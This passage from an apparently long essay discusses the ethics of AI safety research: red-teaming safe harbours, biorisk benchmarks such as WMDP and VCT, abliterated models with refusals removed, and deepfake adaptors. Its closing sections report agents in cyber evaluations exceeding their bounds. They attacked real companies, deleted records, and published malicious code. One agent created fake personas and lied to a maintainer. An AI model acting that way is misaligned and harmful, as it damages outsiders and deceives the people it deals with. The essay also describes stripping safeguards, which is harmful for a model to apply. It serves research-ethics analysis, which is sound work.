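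The conditions of the proposed safe harbour are a reasonable test of whether a researcher may break a company's terms when no safe harbour exists. The fraud researcher would have a fair case if she had asked for permission, used only her own account, sent no letter to anyone, and told the company what she found before she told the public. Her case would be weaker if she could answer the same question with an open-weight model. A company's wish to avoid embarrassment deserves little weight against a real danger to pensioners, but its need to detect fraud deserves more, because a researcher who imitates a swindler makes real ones harder to spot.

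Terms on datasets are harder to override because they may protect people outside the dispute, such as those who wrote the posts in a dataset or those abused in them. The main exception is research on the dataset itself, such as the audits that the NeurIPS code allows.

The safe harbour is also much broader than the evaluation-only norm. Longpre and colleagues' examples of useful red teaming include studies that used companies' own fine-tuning services to remove safeguards. Percy Liang, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote the statement against GPT-4chan. The two positions are compatible, because testing a company's model and reporting the flaw is very different from releasing bots on people who don't know about them.

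### Inherited labels and familiar test items

A researcher who reuses a benchmark also inherits its mistakes. Hu had two newer models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. Overall agreement with the original labels was high, with Cohen's kappa at 0.89 and 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On Aegis, kappa fell to 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. The check included only 25 Aegis items, so those lower scores correspond to roughly four or five disputed labels. The Aegis labels may be wrong, or both models may have misapplied its policy in the same way. Hu could have published corrected labels under the norm, since a correction adds no harmful text, but kept the originals.

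Contamination is harder to fix. If a public test item was in a model's training data, the model may have learned the answer and will score better than it would on a new post. The developers of the WildGuard and Aegis guards trained them on data that overlap with the benchmarks of the same names, and Hu reports those results separately. The general-purpose models may have been trained on any of the seven benchmarks, which date from 2021 to 2024, and many developers don't publish their training data. Contamination would cast more doubt on good scores than on bad ones, because a model that missed half of the harmful items is unlikely to have memorised the right answers.

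Old benchmarks also differ from what moderators see. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled them by hand. They labelled only 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, whereas about half of the items in Safety-Flag are labelled unsafe. About 77% of Gemma's flags on Safety-Flag are correct. If its error rates stayed the same on random Bluesky posts, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

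The new posts also cast doubt on Hu's finding that the guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models in Safety-Flag. Majumdar and colleagues found that a newer version of Llama Guard, using its own categories, flagged 15% of posts from reputable organisations, all of which human readers had judged safe. The general-purpose model it was built from, using Bluesky's policy, flagged 2%. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they tested different models and many of the Bluesky posts included images. Still, a business that relied on Safety-Flag alone could choose the wrong kind of moderator.

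To learn this, Majumdar and colleagues had to make a new dataset, which includes some graphic or sexual content. They wrote none of the posts themselves, and they released them through a gated page, *ModerationBench*, for non-commercial use only. This departs slightly from the norm, but the results seem to easily justify it.

### Showing an adversary the weakest moderator

Hu concedes that the leaderboard could help an adversary find a moderator that misses a particular kind of harm. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. OLMo, for example, let through 94% of the harmful BeaverTails items but only 31% of those from WildGuard. The individual verdicts reveal more than the averages because they identify which items got past each model.

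The marginal risk still seems small. Anyone able to exploit the results could probably run a model of this size on 1,400 items without much trouble. They would also need to know which model a platform used and how it phrased its question, because OLMo's behaviour on some benchmarks reversed when Hu swapped two letters. The same table would be more useful to a platform about to rely on OLMo.

Hu could follow the norm of reusing existing harmful material because other researchers had already produced some. ToxiGen used a machine to generate hateful statements, and BeaverTails collected harmful exchanges. The norm works better as a default for researchers whose questions existing material can answer. Those who first wanted to measure what models know about biological weapons had no such material and had to write the questions themselves.

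## WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test: dangerous knowledge measured with written questions

An exam on biological weapons could teach something to anyone who read it, especially if it included the answers, so AI companies used to keep such tests private. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that private tests kept other researchers from measuring the danger or working to reduce it, and that each test covered only a few routes to harm. They published a test made of proxy questions instead. A year later, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risk, reported results from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) but did not release its questions to the public. People from both organisations had also worked on WMDP, so the decision to withhold the VCT questions was probably due to their content rather than a disagreement about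 openness.

### Questions next to the danger

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. It has 4,157 questions in one version of the paper (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry) and 3,668 in later work.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first worked out the stages of an attack and where a language model might help. They then looked for specialised knowledge that an attacker would need but could not use directly. Li and colleagues describe this as a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous knowledge. The writers left out general science because it was too harmless to be worth testing, and instructions for making a weapon because they were too dangerous to print.

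Suppose a bakery wants to know whether a chat model could reproduce its secret croissant recipe. It can't print the recipe in a public test, so it asks this:

Why do bakers chill croissant dough between folds?

- (A) To keep the yeast from dying
- (B) To keep the butter solid, in separate layers
- (C) To dissolve the sugar
- (D) To make the crust brown sooner

The answer is B, and it reveals nothing about the recipe. This question tests a component of the secret. A question about Danish pastry would test a neighbour, and one about how gluten forms would test a precursor. A model that fails a hundred such questions almost certainly can't reproduce the croissants, but it could pass them all and still not know the recipe.

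Li and colleagues interpret WMDP scores in the same lopsided way. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps a weapon requires.

### Screening, and the questions left out

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. Experts also flagged questions they thought gave away sensitive information, and Li and colleagues removed all of them. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged each question in those subjects. The team also checked the benchmark against US export controls with help from lawyers.

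The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more dangerous ones. But two models is a small sample, and both sets of questions were written through the same process, so a model that had learned to handle that style of question might do well on both.

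Li and colleagues published a fairly safe test, but in making it they also produced 122 questions that they considered too dangerous to publish, and those questions still exist.

### The texts for unlearning

WMDP is also meant to help researchers with unlearning, which means training a model further so that it loses selected knowledge. Unlearning requires texts about whatever the model should forget, so Li and colleagues collected biology papers from the public database PubMed, including the papers used to write the questions, and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub.

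Their method cut one model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its score on that test's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. Further training on cybersecurity texts restored the cybersecurity knowledge that the method had removed, so the method offers little protection for open-weight models.

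Texts chosen to make a model forget something could also be used to teach it the same thing. Li and colleagues released their comparison texts on general biology and computing openly, but researchers have to request the biology papers used for unlearning. Each of those papers was already public, so restricting access hides only which ones were selected. This is a sensible precaution against attention hazard, because a reader could use the list to find the papers that matter.

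Li and colleagues also generated a very small amount of harmful output. To test whether an attacker could recover the unlearned knowledge, they reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question as open-ended requests and ran an automated jailbreak on them. The original model began to answer within 50 steps of the attack, while the model after unlearning still produced gibberish after 2,500. The paper includes only the beginning of each successful answer.

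Researchers still use the public questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with older ones on WMDP. Making the same comparison on a company's private test would have required the company's permission.

### Practical problems from the virology laboratory

WMDP soon became too easy to distinguish between the best models. GPT-4 already scored 81.6% on the biology questions in the original paper. According to AI Frontiers' commentary on the VCT results, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), OpenAI's o1 later scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. WMDP also mostly tests theory, and people can know the theory without having the practical skill to apply it.

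The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a person or model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. The equivalent question about baking would include a photograph of a flat, greasy croissant and a list of explanations to choose from. SecureBio developed the 322 questions with 57 virologists, who drew many of them from problems in their own experiments. The questions cover methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but leave out overtly hazardous material. Many include images, and a correct answer must include every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

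Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access and questions in their own specialities (*Reasoning4Sciences*, 2026). An answer with any mistake scores nothing, so this figure is more useful as a standard for comparison than as an estimate of how often virologists misjudge experiments. When the test was published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that it beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that the best score on the text-only questions had more than quadrupled among models released since November 2022.

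Scores have risen more slowly since then. An early version of GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A July 2026 revision of the test has 279 questions, 107 of which need no image. On those 107, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 52% for Beam, a model from Reflection AI, and 21.1% for experts. Beam's score matters because Beam is an open-weight model, so Reflection can't filter what people ask their own copies.

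### Publishing the questions or restricting them

SecureBio had a stronger reason than Li and colleagues to keep its questions private. Many WMDP questions come from published papers, so they reveal little that a reader couldn't find in a library. The VCT's problems were chosen to be hard to solve by searching the web, which makes them a good test but also raises the marginal risk of publishing them. With their answers, the questions would give readers 322 pieces of practical advice that are hard to find elsewhere.

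Public questions, however, are open to contamination. Li and colleagues admit that models had probably seen many of the papers behind their biology questions, and may have memorised facts without understanding them. This makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is less worrying than making it look safer than it is. A developer with the questions could do the latter by training a model to fail them while leaving most of its dangerous knowledge in place. Li and colleagues did not use the questions themselves for unlearning, and they warn that a low WMDP score after unlearning could give a false sense of safety.

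A restricted test makes both problems less likely, but outsiders have to trust its owner. They can't check whether an answer in the VCT is wrong, or see which questions changed when the test shrank from 322 questions to 279. To earn that trust, SecureBio publishes its scores on a public dashboard and follows written principles for independent assessment. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the most out of the model but kept control of its methods. Independent confirmation is harder to find. Justen's study covered 27 models and ran each benchmark ten times, but Justen had listed SecureBio as an affiliation in the WMDP paper. This suggests that few people can check the results, though it is no reason to doubt them.

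The questions are not completely secret either. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that major AI companies share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The companies that could benefit most from training on the questions therefore have access to them, and outsiders also have to trust these companies not to train on them.

A partial solution would be to publish most of a test and hold back the rest, as Li and colleagues did with their 122 questions. If a new model did much better on the public part, it had probably seen those questions. If it did much worse, its developer might have trained it to fail them. This would suit a test like WMDP, but it wouldn't make the VCT's questions safer to publish.

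### Beginners in a laboratory

AI Frontiers took the VCT results as evidence that public models raise the risk of biological attack "by orders of magnitude", because the models give virologists' skills to hundreds of millions of people. That conclusion depends on a model's answers being helpful to somebody who isn't a virologist.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a randomised trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone.

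The participants had five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells, so the trial used a proxy too. The participants had no protocol and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues had chosen the AI models, including o3, partly for their VCT scores. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

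The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant in the full group. The largest advantage for people with models was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others.

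The trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI access also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

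AI models help beginners a great deal with written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on a set of written and computer-based tests that included the VCT. The beginners could therefore get useful answers from the models when someone else had written the questions.

An expert who writes a VCT question has already noticed what matters in the experiment and described it in the right terms, but participants in the laboratory had to work out the question for themselves. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Some skills are also hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants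 may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image, but heavier users did no better at growing cells.

VCT scores may better indicate how much a model could help a trained biologist, who can ask a precise question and spot a bad answer. Hong and colleagues did not test that group. After talking to GPT-5.5 at length, SecureBio's experts judged that its cautious, high-level answers would probably do little for beginners but might help experienced people. This judgement is informal but consistent with the trial.

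The trial also needs repeating with newer models. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as a worst-case estimate, and they tested beginners with only four hours of training in using AI models. The trial compares well ethically with Kilcher's bots, because the participants gave informed consent, an ethics board approved the protocol, and an advisory board considered the risks of publishing. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that advisory board. The study produced chat logs and made some participants better at growing cells, but it did not create a harmful model.

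### When the tests no longer rule anything out

Written tests are most useful when models do badly on them, provided that the models answer as well as they can. In another SecureBio test, about viruses of particular concern, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Those questions may have been easier, but a tester who counted the refusals as wrong answers would still have badly underestimated Opus 4's ability.

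The best models now do well on these tests, so developers can no longer cite low scores as evidence that those models lack dangerous knowledge. Ho and Berg's *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk* quotes Anthropic's reason for putting stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4: "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is the company's safety level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not shown that the model would provide this help, but it added the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. This seems a reasonable way to use a test that is better at ruling out danger than at proving it.

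SecureBio is moving beyond written questions. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, say that its tests should go from measuring whether a model knows biology to measuring whether it "meaningfully expand[s] harmful biological capabilities". In one newer test, a model has to design genetic sequences that would get past the safety checks of companies that sell DNA. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusal training usually succeeded against one commercial system, using a known method that SecureBio says would be inconvenient in practice. This task is closer to what a criminal would ask for, but the logs presumably contain the sequences, which are closer to something a criminal could use than the single-letter answers to WMDP questions.

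## Studying modified models that other people have uploaded

SecureBio could test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusal training, presumably because OpenAI supplied one. Researchers without such an arrangement can use Hugging Face, where people upload open-weight models they have altered to stop refusing. A researcher can download one, ask it and the original the same questions, and learn something about harmful modification without modifying a model herself. This keeps her within the evaluation-only norm, provided she handles the answers carefully. But she has no control over how the models were altered, and often she can't find out.

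### How many there are

The most common method is now abliteration, which means editing a model's parameters so that it loses the ability to refuse. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that Hugging Face has over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. It cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that abliterated models outnumber those altered by other methods. Free tools now automate most of the process. The developer of one tool told the Financial Times that, by his own count, people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

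Other counts differ. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 altered models, made by any method between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories, and according to 10a Labs, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,000 models. Some of these totals include copies, and the searches used different keywords. Sokhansanj's included "roleplay", which probably also catches models made for interactive fiction. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort its search results and didn't check a sample by hand. There are clearly thousands of altered models, but no single total is very reliable.

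Download counts are an even rougher estimate of the number of users. Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a newly rented server downloads it again each time, so 13 million downloads could come from far fewer people.

It is also hard to know what those people do with the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. NPR's evidence of harm is anecdotal. For example, a man in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. NPR's interviewees also mention legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

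### Toxicity in models that strangers had fine-tuned

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested uploaded models alongside models they had fine-tuned themselves. The models are old and small, so the reported percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but few studies show so clearly what each approach can reveal.

Hawkins and colleagues started with six chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. For each one, they picked two popular versions that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded. Some of these 12 versions were meant to be better at a particular language, and two had had their refusals removed. The researchers also fine-tuned each of the six originals on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that contains no intentionally toxic text. They tested 28 models in total, including four earlier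 versions without chat training.

Each model received 2,400 prompts from existing datasets, 1,000 of them selected for severe toxicity. An automatic classifier then judged whether each reply was abusive towards a group. These are the shares of replies it judged toxic:

| Chat model | As released | After harmless fine-tuning | Two uploaded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.0% (refusals removed), 6.0% |
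| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 4.0% (German), 5.5% (Chinese) |
| Gemma-2B | 1.1% | 8.8% | 2.4% (customer support), 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0.8% (refusals removed), 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.0%, 3.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | 6.4% | 4.8% (Italian), 3.6% (Japanese) |

Fine-tuning on harmless data made five of the six models more toxic. The results for the uploaded versions are harder to interpret. The Llama-2 version with refusals removed was clearly more toxic than the original, but the Gemma-2-2B version was hardly more toxic. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the two uploaders may have used different data, but the models' documentation didn't show whether they had. The choice of prompts may also explain the difference. Most are unfinished sentences for the model to continue, which a model rarely has reason to refuse, so removing refusals may not change much.

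Their own fine-tuning gave the firmer result because they knew exactly what they had changed. It also produced five models that were more toxic than the originals, even though the data and the purpose were harmless. The increase hardly makes the models dangerous, since Gemma-2B had a toxicity rate of 5.0% before Google gave it any chat training. But it shows that researchers can't rule out creating a worse model just by choosing harmless data.

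The uploaded versions showed which models people were using. Together with the originals, they had been downloaded a very large number of times, and none of the uploaders had published a safety evaluation. A user who downloaded a customer-support model had no way of knowing that it was about twice as likely as the original to produce abuse.

### Deepfake models that the researchers never ran

A year later, the same three researchers studied a more harmful kind of model. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted image models that people had fine-tuned to depict real, identifiable individuals. They worked from the models' names, tags, descriptions and download counts rather than running them, because every test image would have been another picture of someone who hadn't agreed to it. The University of Oxford's research ethics committee approved the study.

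The researchers first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four-fifths were tagged as LoRA adaptors. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

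The count depends on uploaders using the tag honestly, so the second part of the study is a useful check. Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from the popular Stable Diffusion and Flux families on Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged whether each model's maker meant it to depict a real person. Just over 2,000 did, and 96% of those models depicted women.

The study can't show how convincing the images are or how many are sexual. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had "nude". Uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people on its pages but had no explicit rule against a model that could make them. Many pages displayed example images that looked almost like photographs. Uploaders presumably choose their best results, so the examples are weaker evidence of what an ordinary user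 would get.

Hawkins and colleagues lost very little by not generating images. They wanted to know how many of these models existed and whom they depicted, and they could find both from the models' pages. A site that wants to remove models made without consent doesn't need to know how realistic the images are either. Hawkins and colleagues could have measured realism by asking volunteers to be the subjects, but they would have had to fine-tune models of their own. Metadata is also a natural starting point for studying adaptors for child abuse imagery, since producing a test output from one is a crime.

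### The newspaper that altered a model itself

In May 2026 the Financial Times published tests it had carried out with Alice, a company that sells AI security services. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the article, reports that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about attacking a crowd with a toxic gas. It also generated stories describing child sexual abuse and code for stealing credit card details. The article doesn't say who altered the model.

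The newspaper then altered a model itself, using a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

Alice had published a larger test the month before, though it isn't clear whether the Financial Times used any of the same results. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes how the company altered six models and gave them 110 harmful requests, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. One of them had refused every request before it was altered and refused none afterwards.

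Alice sells protection against such risks, so it has an interest in alarming results. The bigger problem is that it reports how often the models complied but doesn't show whether their answers were correct. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models that complied with their requests, but still received wrong DNA sequences.

Sokhansanj ran a similar comparison without modifying any models. Twenty modified models that others had uploaded complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, against 19.2% for unmodified ones. The gap between 80% and Alice's figures may come from different requests, a better tool, or careless work by some uploaders. A researcher who only wanted to know whether people can remove refusals already had a good answer from existing models. Sokhansanj did synthesise new requests, but this departs less from the norm than making a new model.

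The Financial Times gained two things by altering the model itself. It knew exactly what had changed between the first set of answers and the second, though it could have learned most of this by downloading an altered Llama 3.3 and comparing it with Meta's original. More usefully, it found that the alteration took ten minutes. The tool's developer had an incentive to call it fast, and the simplest way to check was to try it. If almost anyone can alter a model that quickly, deleting the uploaded ones will protect people less than a legislator might hope.

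One private copy of an altered Llama 3.3 adds practically no risk, especially if the newspaper deleted it afterwards, which the article doesn't mention. So the alteration broke the norm but seems justified. It is harder to see the need for the question about poison, since a much milder request would have shown equally well that the refusals were gone.

### "Others have already done it"

That defence of the newspaper relies on an argument Kilcher also used for GPT-4chan, that doing it again does no harm because others already have or easily could. The argument's strength depends on what the public can already get.

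The argument that one more modified model adds little risk is strong when a researcher makes another copy of a common modification. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original altered model 2.4 times on average, and that three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its models are still available elsewhere. Someone who wants an altered version of a popular small model already has plenty to choose from, and can't use the one on a researcher's computer.

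Publishing another copy of an altered model can still make some difference if the copy is easier to use. 10a Labs counted about 30 new programs a month on GitHub built on altered models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up before the big increase in the number of altered models, and coincided with the spread of Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with a single command. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models to choose from. A researcher who uploads a compact, well-documented copy "for reproducibility" may therefore increase the use of altered models more than she expects.

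The argument is weak when a researcher is the first to modify a more capable model. Removing refusals gives users access to the model's existing knowledge, and a more capable model usually has more of it. Sokhansanj found that some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion, but a weak model's answers may be useless. A new and much more capable model should therefore be compared with the most capable altered model that the public can already use, rather than with the 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face as a whole.

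Researchers who want to study an altered version of a small model rarely have to wait long for somebody else to make one. The developer of the tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A researcher could have waited a day and tested somebody else's version. Altered versions of large models might take longer to reach most people because they need expensive hardware, but companies have begun to rent them out. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, one company offers altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3 through a web browser and has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Its co-founder says that defenders need such models to imitate attackers. Critics expect people to use them for harm, and both could easily be right.

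A more general problem with the argument is that nearly everyone can use it. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original altered model, and 61% of them had published exactly one. Most of these people could have truthfully said that their upload would make no noticeable difference, but together they created the supply that makes the next upload look harmless. This is a reason for researchers to agree on a rule instead of each estimating the effect of their own upload, though it doesn't prove that any particular researcher does harm.

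### Publicity, and asking for more

Testing other people's models still carries the attention hazard that Bostrom described. 10a Labs publishes the account names of the largest suppliers and their shares of the total, and Orr names the tool that Alice used and charts its rising popularity. Hawkins and colleagues (2024) also name every model they tested. But they chose from the most downloaded models, so a reader could have found the same ones by sorting a list on Hugging Face, and the names let other researchers check the results.

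A ranking of altered models by how well they answer criminal requests would be much worse. The researcher could publish averages and share the model names only with reviewers and the hosting site. This would probably make the work only slightly harder to reproduce.

Researchers sometimes use modified models to draw public attention to a risk. In April 2026, NCITE (2026) brought altered models to Washington and let members of Congress question them. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. This was probably more memorable than a table of compliance rates. But a quick, confident answer doesn't show that the plan would work, or that he couldn't have found the same advice with a search engine, so a demonstration like this can overstate marginal risk.

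Another objection is that treating uploaded models as scientific material makes their uploaders look respectable. This seems weak in most cases. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) used public models without refusals to test a scanner that detects tampering, and reports generating no harmful content. A hosting site would run such a scanner on strangers' uploads, so those uploads are the best material for testing it. If anything, this research works against the uploaders by helping sites detect tampered models.

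The objection becomes serious when a researcher asks for a model or pays for one. The largest supplier of compressed copies takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. The company Venice.ai commissioned an altered model from a well-known producer, and other people then made 73 repackaged versions of it. A researcher who did the same would be responsible for the model's existence, even though she could truthfully write that she had only tested a model made by someone else.

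### What uploaded models can't show

Suppose the researcher from the fraud example downloads an altered model and finds that it writes better scam letters than the original. The uploader may only have removed its refusals, or he may also have trained it on real scam letters, merged it with a model that writes better, or trained it on the benchmark she is using. She may not be able to tell which from the model's page, since 10a Labs could find no sign of the method on the pages of 21% of the original altered models. And if he used stolen or restricted data, she can't honestly promise that her study respects everybody's release terms.

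A researcher who studies uploaded models also has no control group. Hawkins and colleagues had this problem in 2024 with the German and Chinese versions of Llama-3.1. On the most provocative prompts, the German version was less toxic than the original (5.7% against 7.2%), while the Chinese version was more toxic (10.2%). The language, the data or the training method could explain the difference. To find out which, someone would have to train copies of one model in ways that differ in only one respect, as researchers did in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

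Uploaders also choose which models to alter and which results to share, and they probably keep most failures to themselves. A survey of uploaded models could therefore miss any model that resists tampering. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models themselves and found at least one way to make each much more compliant with harmful requests while largely preserving its abilities.

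Finally, most uploaders aren't trying to build the most dangerous model they can. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the altered models and copies have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home computers, and many of their makers probably just wanted a model that doesn't refuse. Tests of these models likely underestimate what a well-funded group could make by fine-tuning a large model for one harmful task. They are better evidence of what an ordinary criminal can download today, which may be all the fraud researcher needs to know.

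## Evaluations of 2026 in which models acted on real systems

Researchers who follow the evaluation-only norm treat testing an existing model as the harmless option because the test produces only text. If a researcher downloads an altered model and collects the scam letters it writes, no pensioner receives one unless somebody sends it. That assumption became less safe in 2026, because companies and governments increasingly test models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser and a command line over many steps to complete a task. If a researcher gives the model an email account and tells it to win a pensioner's trust, it may email a real pensioner.

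### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what the most capable models could do for an attacker. In July 2026 it ran seven models through 122 attempts at a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had switched off the classifiers that developers normally use to block such work, and had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the attempts took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

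The models took these actions in ten of 122 runs (about 8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none.

Most of the actions came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, created several fake people to vouch for the code, and pressed a real maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for targets of the exercise because of coincidental matches. When a stranger on GitHub called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the code with a new version and claimed to have fixed an accident. In a separate run, another agent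 left account details in public for other agents to find, and some later used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also went out of bounds by opening accounts with several internet companies and putting attack tools online, apparently for use against the simulated network, though this was less alarming than deceiving a person.

AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They have found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

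The agents did these things while trying to finish the exercise. In some runs a faulty prompt had made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. AISI says it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. Any tester who reuses an old set-up on a newer model could make the same mistake.

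### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic had disclosed more damaging incidents a few days earlier. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face's working systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which models had broken into three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

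| Model | Status when tested | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unreleased | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | In pre-release tests | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | In pre-release tests | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's live database |
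| Internal research model | Never public | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

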